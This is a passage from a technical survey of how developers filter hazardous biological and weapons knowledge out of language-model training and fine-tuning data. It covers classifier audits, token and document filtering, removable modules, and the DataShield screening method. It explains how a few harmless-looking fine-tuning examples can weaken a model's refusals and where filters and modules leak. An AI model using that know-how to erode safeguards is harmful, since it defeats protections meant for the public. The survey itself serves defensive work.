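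In the same audit, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions. The 88.5% figure doesn't apply to the whole web, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems gave conflicting results. Still, it suggests the filters remove a lot of text that ordinary readers would leave alone.

These filters target sexual and hateful language, not method detail, so a CBRN filter may not have the same percentages. But it could still be biased. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed a news summary about deadly viruses and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A filter that often removes such documents would leave a model with less information about places that have had epidemics. Before training, developers can check for this bias by comparing removal rates for news about different countries,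 or for pages in different varieties of English.

### Auditing by hand

People have to read some of the documents to choose a classifier and to check the final filter. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how volunteers labeled a representative sample of the real fine-tuning data for Apertus, an open model trained on a Swiss supercomputer. The team tested several classifiers on that sample, then used the chosen one to label the complete set. Anthropic's generated documents would have been less suitable for this test.

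Precision is fairly easy to audit. If reviewers read 400 documents drawn at random from those the filter removed, and half turn out to be harmful, the true precision is probably within five points of 50%. With 100 documents, the margin is about ten points. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents their classifier flagged and found that these matched the harmful content they wanted to remove. That is reassuring about precision, but it doesn't show what the classifier missed.

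Measuring recall requires finding harmful documents that the filter kept, and these are extremely rare. In the example with one billion documents, the filter keeps about 989 million, and roughly one in 20,000 of those (50,000 in total) is harmful. A small random sample will usually contain none of them, and China's 4,000-item check has the same weakness.

Even if reviewers read *n* random documents and find no harmful ones, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). If they find none in 3,000, the rate could still be 0.1%, the same as before filtering. To show that no more than 50,000 harmful documents remained, they would have to read about 60,000 documents and find none.

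Reviewers can find misses with less reading by looking where they are likely to be. They can sample heavily from documents that scored just below the threshold and from those that one tool cleared and another flagged, then weight the results by how common each group is. They can also run the filter on documents already known to be harmful. Mendu and colleagues tested their first-stage prompt on about 200 such pages and it caught all of them, so by the same rule it probably misses no more than 1.5% of similar pages. But they had found those pages by using search engines to look for the topics in their own rule, so the prompt may miss harmful pages that search engines don't easily turn up.

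O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filter's accuracy on the training data because labeling enough of it would have been too much work. They read a few removed documents from each source and concluded that the false alarm rate was probably high.

Each category of harm also needs its own sample. Mendu and colleagues' experts labeled 491 pages, but only 12 were toxic pages about self-harm. GPT-4o caught 10 of those 12, a recall of 83%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The experts would have needed around 55 such pages to narrow that range to ten points either way.

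## Remove the material, or isolate it inside the model

When a classifier flags a passage, the simplest choice is to delete the whole document, as O'Brien's and Chen's teams did. A developer can also delete only the flagged words, rewrite them, mark them, or let the model learn them in a part of the network that the developer can later remove.

Suppose a chef's memoir contains a full hollandaise recipe, and a developer wants a model that can't explain how to make hollandaise. The options differ in how much of the memoir the model is trained on and in whether any of its parameters store the recipe.

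### Drop the document and fill the gap

Removing a whole document also removes its harmless text. Rathi and Radford measured this loss in their experiment on filtering medical text. Their document classifier flagged 18% of web documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document also leaves medical text in many of the documents it keeps, since 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

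The developer can replace the removed text with other text, as Chen and colleagues did by drawing from a larger pool. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a 254-million-parameter model on the rest for the usual number of steps. This model made smaller errors than an unfiltered model on general subjects such as history and geography, because more of its training was on those subjects. But it made larger errors on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the subjects closest to biology.

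General replacement text therefore doesn't repair the damage where it is worst. Harmless text on the same subject might, such as a history of vaccines in place of a virology protocol, but neither team tried this. It could also undo part of the filter, because a model may use harmless background to work out the missing steps. A developer who filters only a narrow set of details risks little by adding such text, but one who removes a whole scientific domain would be restoring some of what they removed.

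### Skip the flagged tokens or blank them out

If a classifier can label single tokens, the developer can keep the memoir and remove only the recipe. The simpler way is to skip learning on the flagged tokens, which researchers call loss masking. The model still reads the whole memoir, but the training program ignores its errors on the recipe:

training error = Σ mₜ × (−log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the model gave token *t*, and mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. With mₜ at 0, the model is not trained to predict "three yolks". But it still uses those words to predict the unflagged ones after them, so it may learn something about how the flagged and unflagged words relate.

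Blanking prevents this by replacing each flagged token with the same placeholder during training. The placeholder shows that something is missing but not what it was. The surrounding sentences then make less sense, so the model learns less from them.

### Rathi and Radford's medical experiment

Rathi and Radford compared dropping documents, skipping tokens and blanking tokens out. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They counted clinical knowledge, virology and immunology as medicine, but not public health or psychiatry.

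Rathi and Radford had no large collection of text with every medical word labeled, so they made one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They applied it to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had one Claude model describe each feature in words, and had another pick out the 600 whose descriptions concerned medicine. They labeled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. This let them label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train the small classifier that scanned the full collection.

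To compare filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, the researchers removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens with each method and trained 521-million-parameter models on the remaining text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering always left the model better at biology.

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores on other sciences and the humanities held up, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. On common health questions that required a written answer, token filtering reduced accuracy much more than document filtering did. Token-filtered models were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

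Some of those answers were fluent but wrong. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained on blanked text answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. An answer like this could mislead a user who didn't know the model had a gap, so a developer would want the model to decline such questions.

Earlier research on toxic text had found that models trained on less of it are harder to teach to respond to it properly. To test whether removing knowledge causes the same problem, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. On new questions, the model trained on blanked text refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused general questions hardly more often. The model that had skipped tokens refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained without the flagged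 documents refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the model trained on blanked text learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easier than judging whether a text is harmful. Document filtering may fail here because many of the remaining documents still contain some medical words. If this explanation is right, a developer could probably teach a filtered model to refuse a whole missing subject, but not to refuse one part of it and answer another. In a separate test, small filtered models recognized medical text about as well as an unfiltered one, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

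### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

Rathi and Radford expressed the strength of each filter as a compute slowdown:

compute slowdown = C(filtered) ÷ C(matching)

C(filtered) is the number of operations used to train the filtered model. C(matching) is the number an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medicine, the forget domain. The estimate of C(matching) comes from the errors of unfiltered models of several sizes.

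For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, blanking tokens gave a slowdown of about 7,000, and dropping documents gave about 30. Take a model trained with 10²⁰ operations:

- With a slowdown of 7,000, it knows as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 10²⁰ ÷ 7,000, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is 0.014% of the compute.
- With a slowdown of 30, it matches an unfiltered model trained with about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 3.3% of the compute.

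Restoring the model's medical knowledge would probably take more than the 7,000-fold increase in compute that the slowdown suggests, because the filtered models' medical error fell more slowly as compute grew.

The 7,000 figure is a rough estimate, in the thousands. Training compute for models like these grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest model in the series used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. The estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained.

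Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. The slowdown could also be smaller for a narrow set of weapons details, because filtering them would leave much more of the closely related text in place than filtering a subject as broad as medicine.

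### Train against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi tested both kinds of filter again in November 2026, also with medicine as the subject to be forgotten. In their largest models, with 1.03 billion parameters, each filter removed 20% of the tokens. Compared with an unfiltered model, blanking tokens raised the error on medical questions by 3.04 and on biology questions by 1.01. Dropping documents raised them by 1.27 and 0.44. The token filter raised the error more than twice as much in both subjects, so it was stronger but no more selective. These results are compatible with those of Rathi and Radford, who compared filters that had removed equal amounts of medical knowledge. But a developer who switches from documents to tokens and removes just as much text would probably see a greater loss in neighboring subjects.

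They also used the most strongly medical of the deleted documents. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that adjusted the parameters to make those documents harder to predict. At the largest model size, this raised the medical error by 4.09 and the biology error by only 0.59, a better result on both subjects than blanking tokens. Restoring the medical knowledge also took many times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone.

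False alarms do more harm with this method than with an ordinary filter. If a filter wrongly flags an article on Ebola, the model doesn't see the article, but this method can train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi reduced the risk by using only the highest-scoring documents, which held 5% of all tokens. They did not test how much a less accurate classifier would hurt.

### Rewrite the passage

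*Safety Pretraining* used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite harmful web text. The model added context explaining the risks, and every sentence was meant to be safe when read alone. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of new training text.

The aim was to keep the essential facts and change how the text presents them. This suits hate speech better than detailed descriptions of harmful methods, because a reader can still learn a method from instructions that carry a warning.

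A developer could still use rewriting on method detail by telling the rewriter to drop the amounts, the sequence and the fixes. The training text would then include the fact that the chef learned to make hollandaise in Lyon and ruined the first six batches, but not how the seventh worked. This also easily produces harmless replacement text on the same subject. The developer would have to run the classifier again on the rewritten text, since an 8-billion-parameter rewriter will sometimes miss a detail.

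### When to start

Rathi and Radford also trained models that began skipping medical tokens only partway through pretraining. Waiting until 40% of the training was over made the filter about ten times less effective. A developer who filtered only the last part of the data to save money would lose most of the benefit.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added rewritten text, conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and in some runs tags on harmful text. They introduced these materials at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that received them after 20% or 60% complied with harmful requests least often. Among models tested straight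 after pretraining, the one that never received them did worst. Average scores on seven tests of general ability stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, so the timing had little effect on general ability.

The two findings are compatible because Rathi and Radford trained their late-starting models on medical text in the early phase, while Sam and colleagues trained theirs only on safe text until they introduced the new material. Both results are consistent with filtering from the first token, and a developer who also wants to add rewritten text could add it partway through training.

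The second piece of advice is weaker because starting later also means adding less material, and a moderate amount may simply work best. Sam and colleagues also measured conduct (whether a model goes along with a request), which responds to filtering differently from knowledge, so their experiment can't show whether rewriting kept any method out of the models.

The best time to introduce the tags also depended on how the model generated text. A model trained on tagged data can draft several continuations at once, and the developer can discard those the model predicts are most likely to lead to a harmful tag. For this technique, introducing the tags at the start of training worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what they meant.

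### Mark the passage and keep the knowledge

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue against removing hazardous knowledge at all. Their method, token inoculation, continues pretraining an existing model on text in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Users never receive the marker, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

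In a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. The model's average on general and biology tests fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. When the model had to write out its answers, it refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48% for a model that had learned only to refuse. Lee and colleagues believe a model that knows the dangerous answers can better tell which questions lead to them.

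However, the knowledge stays in the parameters. Lee and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the weights private, and they acknowledge that preserving hazardous knowledge is risky if someone gets around the condition. The method therefore can't be the only protection for an open-weight model, and it is closer to a more careful form of refusal training than to a filter.

### Reserve a part of the network

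The remaining option is to let the model learn the material but control which part of the network stores it. Researchers call this gradient routing, after the gradient, which is the set of adjustments that training on a piece of text would make to the model's parameters.

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Training then followed different rules for different text:

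- For an article labeled as biology, the program discarded every adjustment outside the reserved part.
- For some of the other articles, it switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- For the remaining articles, which it treated as unlabeled, it trained the whole network as usual.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's biology knowledge. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered text. The method made training 5% to 6% less efficient.

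The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missed documents. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Once the reserved part had learned Spanish from labeled text, unlabeled Spanish mostly changed that part too. In larger models, less Spanish leaked outside the reserved part, although the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

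### Removable modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They wanted one training run to produce many versions of a model, each with different specialist knowledge. They started from an ordinary network and added four small modules to each layer, next to the large block that does much of the layer's processing, which they call the core:

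layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web pages, general scientific papers and other code, plus about 40 million tokens from each specialist subject. For a virology paper, they switched on both the core and the virology module. They always updated the module but updated the core only half the time, so that most of the specialist learning would go into the module. For general text, they updated the core every time and switched on a random module a fifth of the time, so that the core would work with or without a module.

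To make a version without virology, the developer switches off the virology module. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the modular model, one with no specialist subject and four with one subject each, with five separate models they had trained on filtered data. The versions roughly matched the separate models on general knowledge, the subject each version was supposed to know, and the subjects it was supposed to lack. The modular model took one training run instead of five.

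Storing the four modules makes the model about a quarter larger, which takes far less space than keeping five copies. The saving can be larger still, since four modules allow 16 combinations. With all four on, the model did as well on virology as with only the virology module on.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only the virology module on. As the models grew, the modular and filtered models fell further behind an unfiltered model on the subjects they were supposed to lack, but stayed close to it on general knowledge. The likely reason is that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning ordinary English, which they can learn from any text, while larger models gain more from specialist text and so lose more without it. The trend is less certain for the two largest sizes, because each was trained only once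 and the 5-billion-parameter modular model did suspiciously well on virology, which the researchers attribute to their training settings.

The modules had their clearest advantage when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the data and let the whole network train on the rest. They report a compute ratio, the inverse of the slowdown, so a lower figure means better removal. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models 0.85, equivalent to slowdowns of about 1.7 and 1.2. The filtered models did worse because a filter has to treat unlabeled text as safe.

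The slowdown figures can rank methods within each experiment, but the 1.7 and the 7,000 can't be compared with each other because the two experiments measured different things. Rathi and Radford removed medical words from the whole collection and then measured the error on medical words alone. Roland and colleagues labeled whole datasets, so any virology on the general web pages stayed in the core, and they measured the error on every word of a virology paper, most of which is ordinary scientific English.

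The half-labeled result may also overstate how well isolation works with real classifiers, whose misses are not random. A module that has specialized in clean English papers may not absorb the scans and foreign-language pages that classifiers tend to miss.

An ordinary technique did about as well when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, then kept it fixed while they trained a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, for each subject. This also took no more compute than one ordinary run. The adapters interfered with one another when several were on and, like the filter, they failed when half the labels were missing. But a developer with good labels who needs only one specialist subject at a time could get most of the benefit without redesigning the network.

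Modules have other limits. They can't split dual-use knowledge, so switching off the virology module also removes help with vaccine research. Roland and colleagues don't know how later fine-tuning would affect the separation, and they measured the models' prediction error but didn't test them on practical tasks. A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the module, because anyone with the file could turn a switched-off module back on.

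### Choosing among the options

For an open-weight model, the choice is mainly between removing the text before training and deleting a module afterward. Removing the text is safer where the classifier is reliable, because the model never trains on what the filter catches. Modules are worth the extra complexity if the developer expects to miss many documents or wants a second version of the model for vetted users. A developer that keeps its weights private can also use marking, as long as nobody steals them.

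The table lists what each option costs, keeps and risks, including Glarou and Jaggi's method of training against the removed text.

| Option | Cost | What the model keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the document and replace it | Useful text around the passage; finding or writing replacements | Everything the classifier let through | Short passages in other documents still teach the method |
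| Skip learning on flagged tokens | A classifier that labels single tokens | The rest of the document, with its context intact | The model still reads the flagged words and may learn from them |
| Blank out flagged tokens | A token classifier; broken sentences; some loss in neighboring subjects | The rest of the document | Fluent but false answers unless the model learns to decline |
| Train against removed documents | Extra training steps; some loss in neighboring subjects | Most general knowledge | A false alarm trains the model against useful text |
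| Rewrite the passage | Running a language model over all flagged text, then checking the result | The topic, without the steps if the rewriter follows the rule | The rewriter leaves in some of the detail |
| Mark the passage | Further training; private weights | The hazardous knowledge itself | Someone gets around the condition or steals the weights |
| Confine it to a removable module | A more complicated network; training up to 6% less efficient in Shilov and colleagues' test | Full knowledge for chosen users, and general knowledge for everyone | Some knowledge leaks into the core, or the developer releases a copy with the module still in it |

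## Screen the data used for fine-tuning

A developer who has filtered the pretraining text, or deleted a module, can still teach the model a harmful method during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data comes from the developer's own staff, other models, users' conversations and customers' files. None of it has been through the pretraining filter, so it needs its own check.

Fine-tuning sets are also small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. One document among the 410 million in O'Brien and colleagues' web text has very little influence on the model, but one example in a set of 100 is 1% of the training data, and training often goes through the set several times. OpenAI's guide warns that a model can memorize its examples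 instead of learning something general, which is especially dangerous if one of them describes a harmful method.

Small fine-tuning sets are easier to screen than large ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text makes about 100 mistakes in a set of 10,000 examples, and one person can read those in an afternoon. The developer can therefore set a very low threshold for flagging and have people decide which flagged examples to remove.

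### The developer's own examples

Developers pay people to write example answers and to compare pairs of answers the model has produced. Detailed harmful methods can enter the data when an expert includes too much detail in an answer. For example, a virologist asked about laboratory safety might include the protocol. Harmful methods can also enter through the comparisons. When a reviewer correctly marks a detailed harmful answer as the worse of two, that answer stays in the file. Training makes the model less likely to give that answer, but anyone who obtains the file can read it.

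The developer controls all the fine-tuning data, so it can give the writers the exclusion rule before they start and screen the finished set before training. Specialist sets need the closest reading because their ordinary answers look most like the harmful ones. In one version of their late training stage, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the specialist documents they removed with others that their word list had flagged but their classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. A developer could also do this with instruction data, for example by replacing a removed virology answer with a harmless one.

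### Text written by other models

OpenAI's guide describes a common shortcut in which the customer refines a prompt for a large model, saves its good answers, and trains a smaller model on them. If the large model was trained on unfiltered data, it may include details of a harmful method in an answer about something else. For example, it might explain how a poisoner did it when asked for a short history of the case. The smaller model then learns what the filter removed from its own pretraining data. Refusal training in the large model does little to prevent this, because the question was harmless.

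Developers who generate fine-tuning data with a language model can drop prompts that touch the excluded categories, then scan the answers before saving them. Generating the data with a model that was itself trained on filtered data would be safer still. Google advises developers that generating data with a language model is easier to scale than writing it by hand but needs more careful review. Developers who download a generated dataset have no control over the prompts, so they can only scan the answers.

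### Users' conversations

OpenAI's guide lists logged data as a good source of examples, and a Microsoft feature lets customers build fine-tuning sets from their chatbots' real conversations. In this data the user often supplies the details of the method, for instance by pasting in pages of a manual and asking for a summary. A user can also spread a request over twenty messages, each of which looks harmless alone. A classifier should therefore score whole conversations as well as single messages. Conversations in which a safeguard blocked a request are easy to leave out.

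Only the company that holds the logs can screen them, and it should do so before copying anything into a training set. Privacy rules limit how much its staff can read. Microsoft's human reviewers may see a customer's conversations only when the abuse-monitoring system has flagged them or they form part of a suspicious pattern. Amazon Web Services describes its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to what users write. These rules protect users, but they also leave nearly all the screening to a classifier and prevent reviewers from reading a random sample of unflagged conversations to see what it missed.

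### Files that customers upload

Some AI providers train a private copy of a model on a file that a customer uploads. A vaccine company might upload its laboratory protocols to build an assistant for its staff, and an attacker might upload a very similar file. The provider can check the file before training and the model afterward.

Microsoft screens the training file and tests the fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page written for GPT-4 and its variants. It scans the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which category caused the failure. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its release if it gives too many harmful answers in the same four categories. Customers can't change the thresholds.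 None of the categories is specific to weapons or to instructions, although the violence check may catch some of that text.

The main check in OpenAI's guide comes after training. OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one of them. Two of the categories cover instructions for illicit acts and for self-harm, which are similar to detailed descriptions of harmful methods.

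OpenAI also rejects some files before training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes an error message that attributes the rejection to too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or to an attempt to produce outputs that would. OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file. If the account is accurate, OpenAI screens uploads for more than its public tool detects. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban weapons development, including CBRN weapons and explosives, so OpenAI would have grounds to reject files containing weapons text. The guide doesn't describe how OpenAI would find such text.

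A provider can find a harmful protocol in a fine-tuning file more reliably by running the classifier it uses to filter pretraining data on the file before training starts than by testing the finished model. A model could learn the protocol from the file and still pass the test by declining the questions. If the classifier flags a file from a customer such as a vaccine company, the provider can ask the customer to prove its identity.

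Few customers can still use OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed it to new customers in May 2026 and, in July, to organizations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, but their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Some customers may switch to open-weight models and train them on their own computers, where no provider sees the data.

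### Harmless examples that can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe without teaching it any method. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) described experiments on two models. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which cost $0.20, overrode many of the safeguards. The models then complied with requests for bomb instructions and malicious code, which the examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had revealed behavior that was already there. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples written to make the model more responsive to users had a similar effect, and moderation tools did not flag those examples. In the research behind the brief, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data could weaken refusals even when nobody intended it.

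*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens and which examples cause it. The researchers compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Afterward, the model could still tell the two kinds of request apart, but it was more inclined to comply with both.

Their filter measures how far each training example pushes the model toward compliance. They took 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complied and one that refused, and recorded the model's average internal activity on each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages gives a compliance direction, *v*. They then scored each training example:

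score = (activity on the example's answer − activity on the model's own answer) · *v*

A high score means the example's answer is more compliant than the answer the model would have given. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues estimated the activity on the model's own answer from the last token of the question.

They drew 10,000 examples from each of two standard instruction datasets: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, and Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote. They removed the 20% of each sample with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the remaining 8,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in three public tests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

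| Test | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca, all examples | Alpaca, riskiest 20% removed | Dolly, all examples | Dolly, riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | 11.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| HarmBench | 9.5 | 47.5 | 14.5 | 80.0 | 37.5 |
| HEx-PHI | 7.9 | 34.5 | 10.3 | 59.7 | 17.9 |

The filter prevented much of the damage, but the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning, especially with Dolly. The smaller training set can't explain much of the improvement, because removing the 20% of examples that an older method ranked riskiest lowered the first Alpaca figure only from 61.8% to 58.3%. Small gaps between such figures may be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that safety scores become less consistent after fine-tuning.

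An ordinary toxicity filter is no substitute for DataShield. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the Dolly examples with Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 it rated safest. The resulting model answered 55% of the DirectHarm4 requests harmfully, compared with 22% after training on 1,000 random examples and 3% after training on the 1,000 with the lowest DataShield scores.

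The high-scoring examples were mostly long answers to open questions, such as a rambling, affectionate reflection on being a parent. The low-scoring ones were mostly short answers to questions with one correct response, such as whether cats have wings. This is a problem for developers because long answers to open questions are a large part of what people want from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, but their tables don't include the filtered models' performance on ordinary tasks. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a provider could run it on uploaded data but a customer of a closed model could not.

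DataShield filters for conduct rather than method detail, and neither check can replace the other. Suppose a developer wants a model that doesn't know how to make hollandaise. A training example that asks how many yolks go with 200 grams of butter, and answers "three", is method detail, but DataShield would probably rank it among the safest examples because it is short and factual. The reflection on parenthood contains no method, so a method-detail classifier would rightly keep it, although it may weaken the model's refusals.

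Fine-tuning can teach a model a harmful method or weaken its refusals, and a check for one effect can miss the other. A developer could find that refusals are intact and wrongly conclude that the model learned nothing dangerous. A developer could also scan the fine-tuning data for harmful instructions, find none, and release a model that now complies with most harmful requests. Filtering the pretraining data limits the damage in the second case, because a model that never learned a method has less to reveal. It offers no protection in the first, because the fine-tuning data itself contains the method.

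### Handling the harmful examples that safety work needs

Safety researchers can't avoid harmful text altogether, because refusal training and detectors both require harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues' filter, for example, needed 100 harmful answers to find its compliance direction.

Refusal training can work with very little harmful detail. Google describes safety tuning data as mostly pairs of a problematic question and a safe answer, so nobody has to write the harmful answer. The question can usually be short too, because "how do I make this weapon?" teaches a model to decline even if the question lists no ingredients.

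Detectors need more, since they have to learn how a manual differs from a report about one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on expert-labeled proxy knowledge, so they did not have to collect real weapons instructions. They started from the biology collection that accompanies WMDP, which people have to register and apply for. Chen and colleagues did not have to gather manuals either, because they had a version of Claude without refusal training write their harmful examples. But this created a new file that may contain working methods and needs the same protection.

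A provider's upload screening can interfere with this work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a Microsoft customer reported that a training job for a classifier had failed because the file contained violent text. The classifier needed those examples, but the training check blocked the file even though the customer's organization already had permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models. A separate approval for named projects would solve this without relaxing the check for everyone else.

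Harmful examples, and any text that a filter has removed, should be kept in a store that few people can open. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends restricting access to training files, encrypting them, and setting alerts for any sensitive information or jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) they contain. Microsoft's rules for its abuse reviewers are a good, stricter model. Reviewers must use a secure workstation and retrieve records by their identification number, after a manager has approved the request. Under similar rules, a researcher who needs ten examples would never have the whole collection open. The store should also log who opened which record, and someone outside the project should read the log.

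Developers should not release the removed text, even for research, because the filter has gathered scattered details of harmful methods into one place. They should also withhold any list of the examples that DataShield ranks riskiest, because it would show an attacker which harmless-looking text best weakens a model's refusals.

Auditors need to see some of what a filter removed. A random sample of a few hundred documents is enough, so the developer can delete the rest. Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because in many countries a developer can't legally keep even a sample.

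Customers' files are harder to audit. Microsoft logs only the final verdict on whether a model can be deployed. The uploaded file stays in the customer's own storage, where the customer can delete it at any time, and after that nobody can check it for what the screening missed. A provider in this position can still test its screening on files it has written and labeled itself, including some with a single harmful example among hundreds of ordinary ones.

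## Test what the filtered model has lost and kept

Knowing how many documents a filter removed doesn't tell a developer what the model failed to learn. The model may have learned the same facts from text the filter let through, or may not have learned subjects that nobody meant to remove. To find out, the developer has to test the finished model and compare it with a second model.

### Train a pair of models

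The usual design is to pretrain two models with the same architecture, size and training settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. Any gap in their scores that is too large to be due to chance then comes from the filter. O'Brien and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to make causal claims about filtering, which they couldn't do with a single filtered model.

The filtered and unfiltered models also need the same amount of training. Filtering shrinks the dataset, and a model trained on fewer tokens does worse on questions about every subject, which would make the filter look both more effective and more damaging than it is. O'Brien and colleagues made up the difference by training the filtered models on a small part of their text twice.

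Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, has no unfiltered version to compare it with. Its developers left some viral genomes out of the training data, and other researchers later found that fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. A poor score could mean that the filter worked or that the model would have been bad at the task anyway. The 2026 study therefore trained protein models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering.

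Testers then ask both models questions from the forget domain, which the filter should have removed, and the retain domain, which it should have left alone. The retain questions must include the harmless subject closest to the forbidden one, because a broad average can hide losses there. For example, MMLU, a test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects, four of them close to biology. If a filter lowered the scores on two of those four by 20 points each and every subject counted equally, the MMLU average would fall by only 0.7 points.

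### Models trained with and without a biology filter

The most detailed published test of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One training run took about five days on 128 graphics chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000.

The filters used the word list and classifier in different combinations. The strict filter used the word list alone and removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the specialist documents used late in training. A milder filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier to keep some of the specialist documents that the word list would have removed, so it removed about half as many of those.

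O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it could answer half of WMDP's biology questions, then spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. The unfiltered model had therefore learned some of the hazardous material that filtering was meant to remove, but not a great deal.

### How multiple-choice questions mislead

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, where random guessing should score 25%. Question writers probably take more care to make the correct answer precise, which makes it longer.

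For example, suppose a question asks what keeps hollandaise from splitting and offers "salt", "a hot pan", "lemon juice" and "lecithin from the egg yolk, which coats the droplets of butter and stops them from merging". Someone who had never heard of lecithin would still pick the last option.

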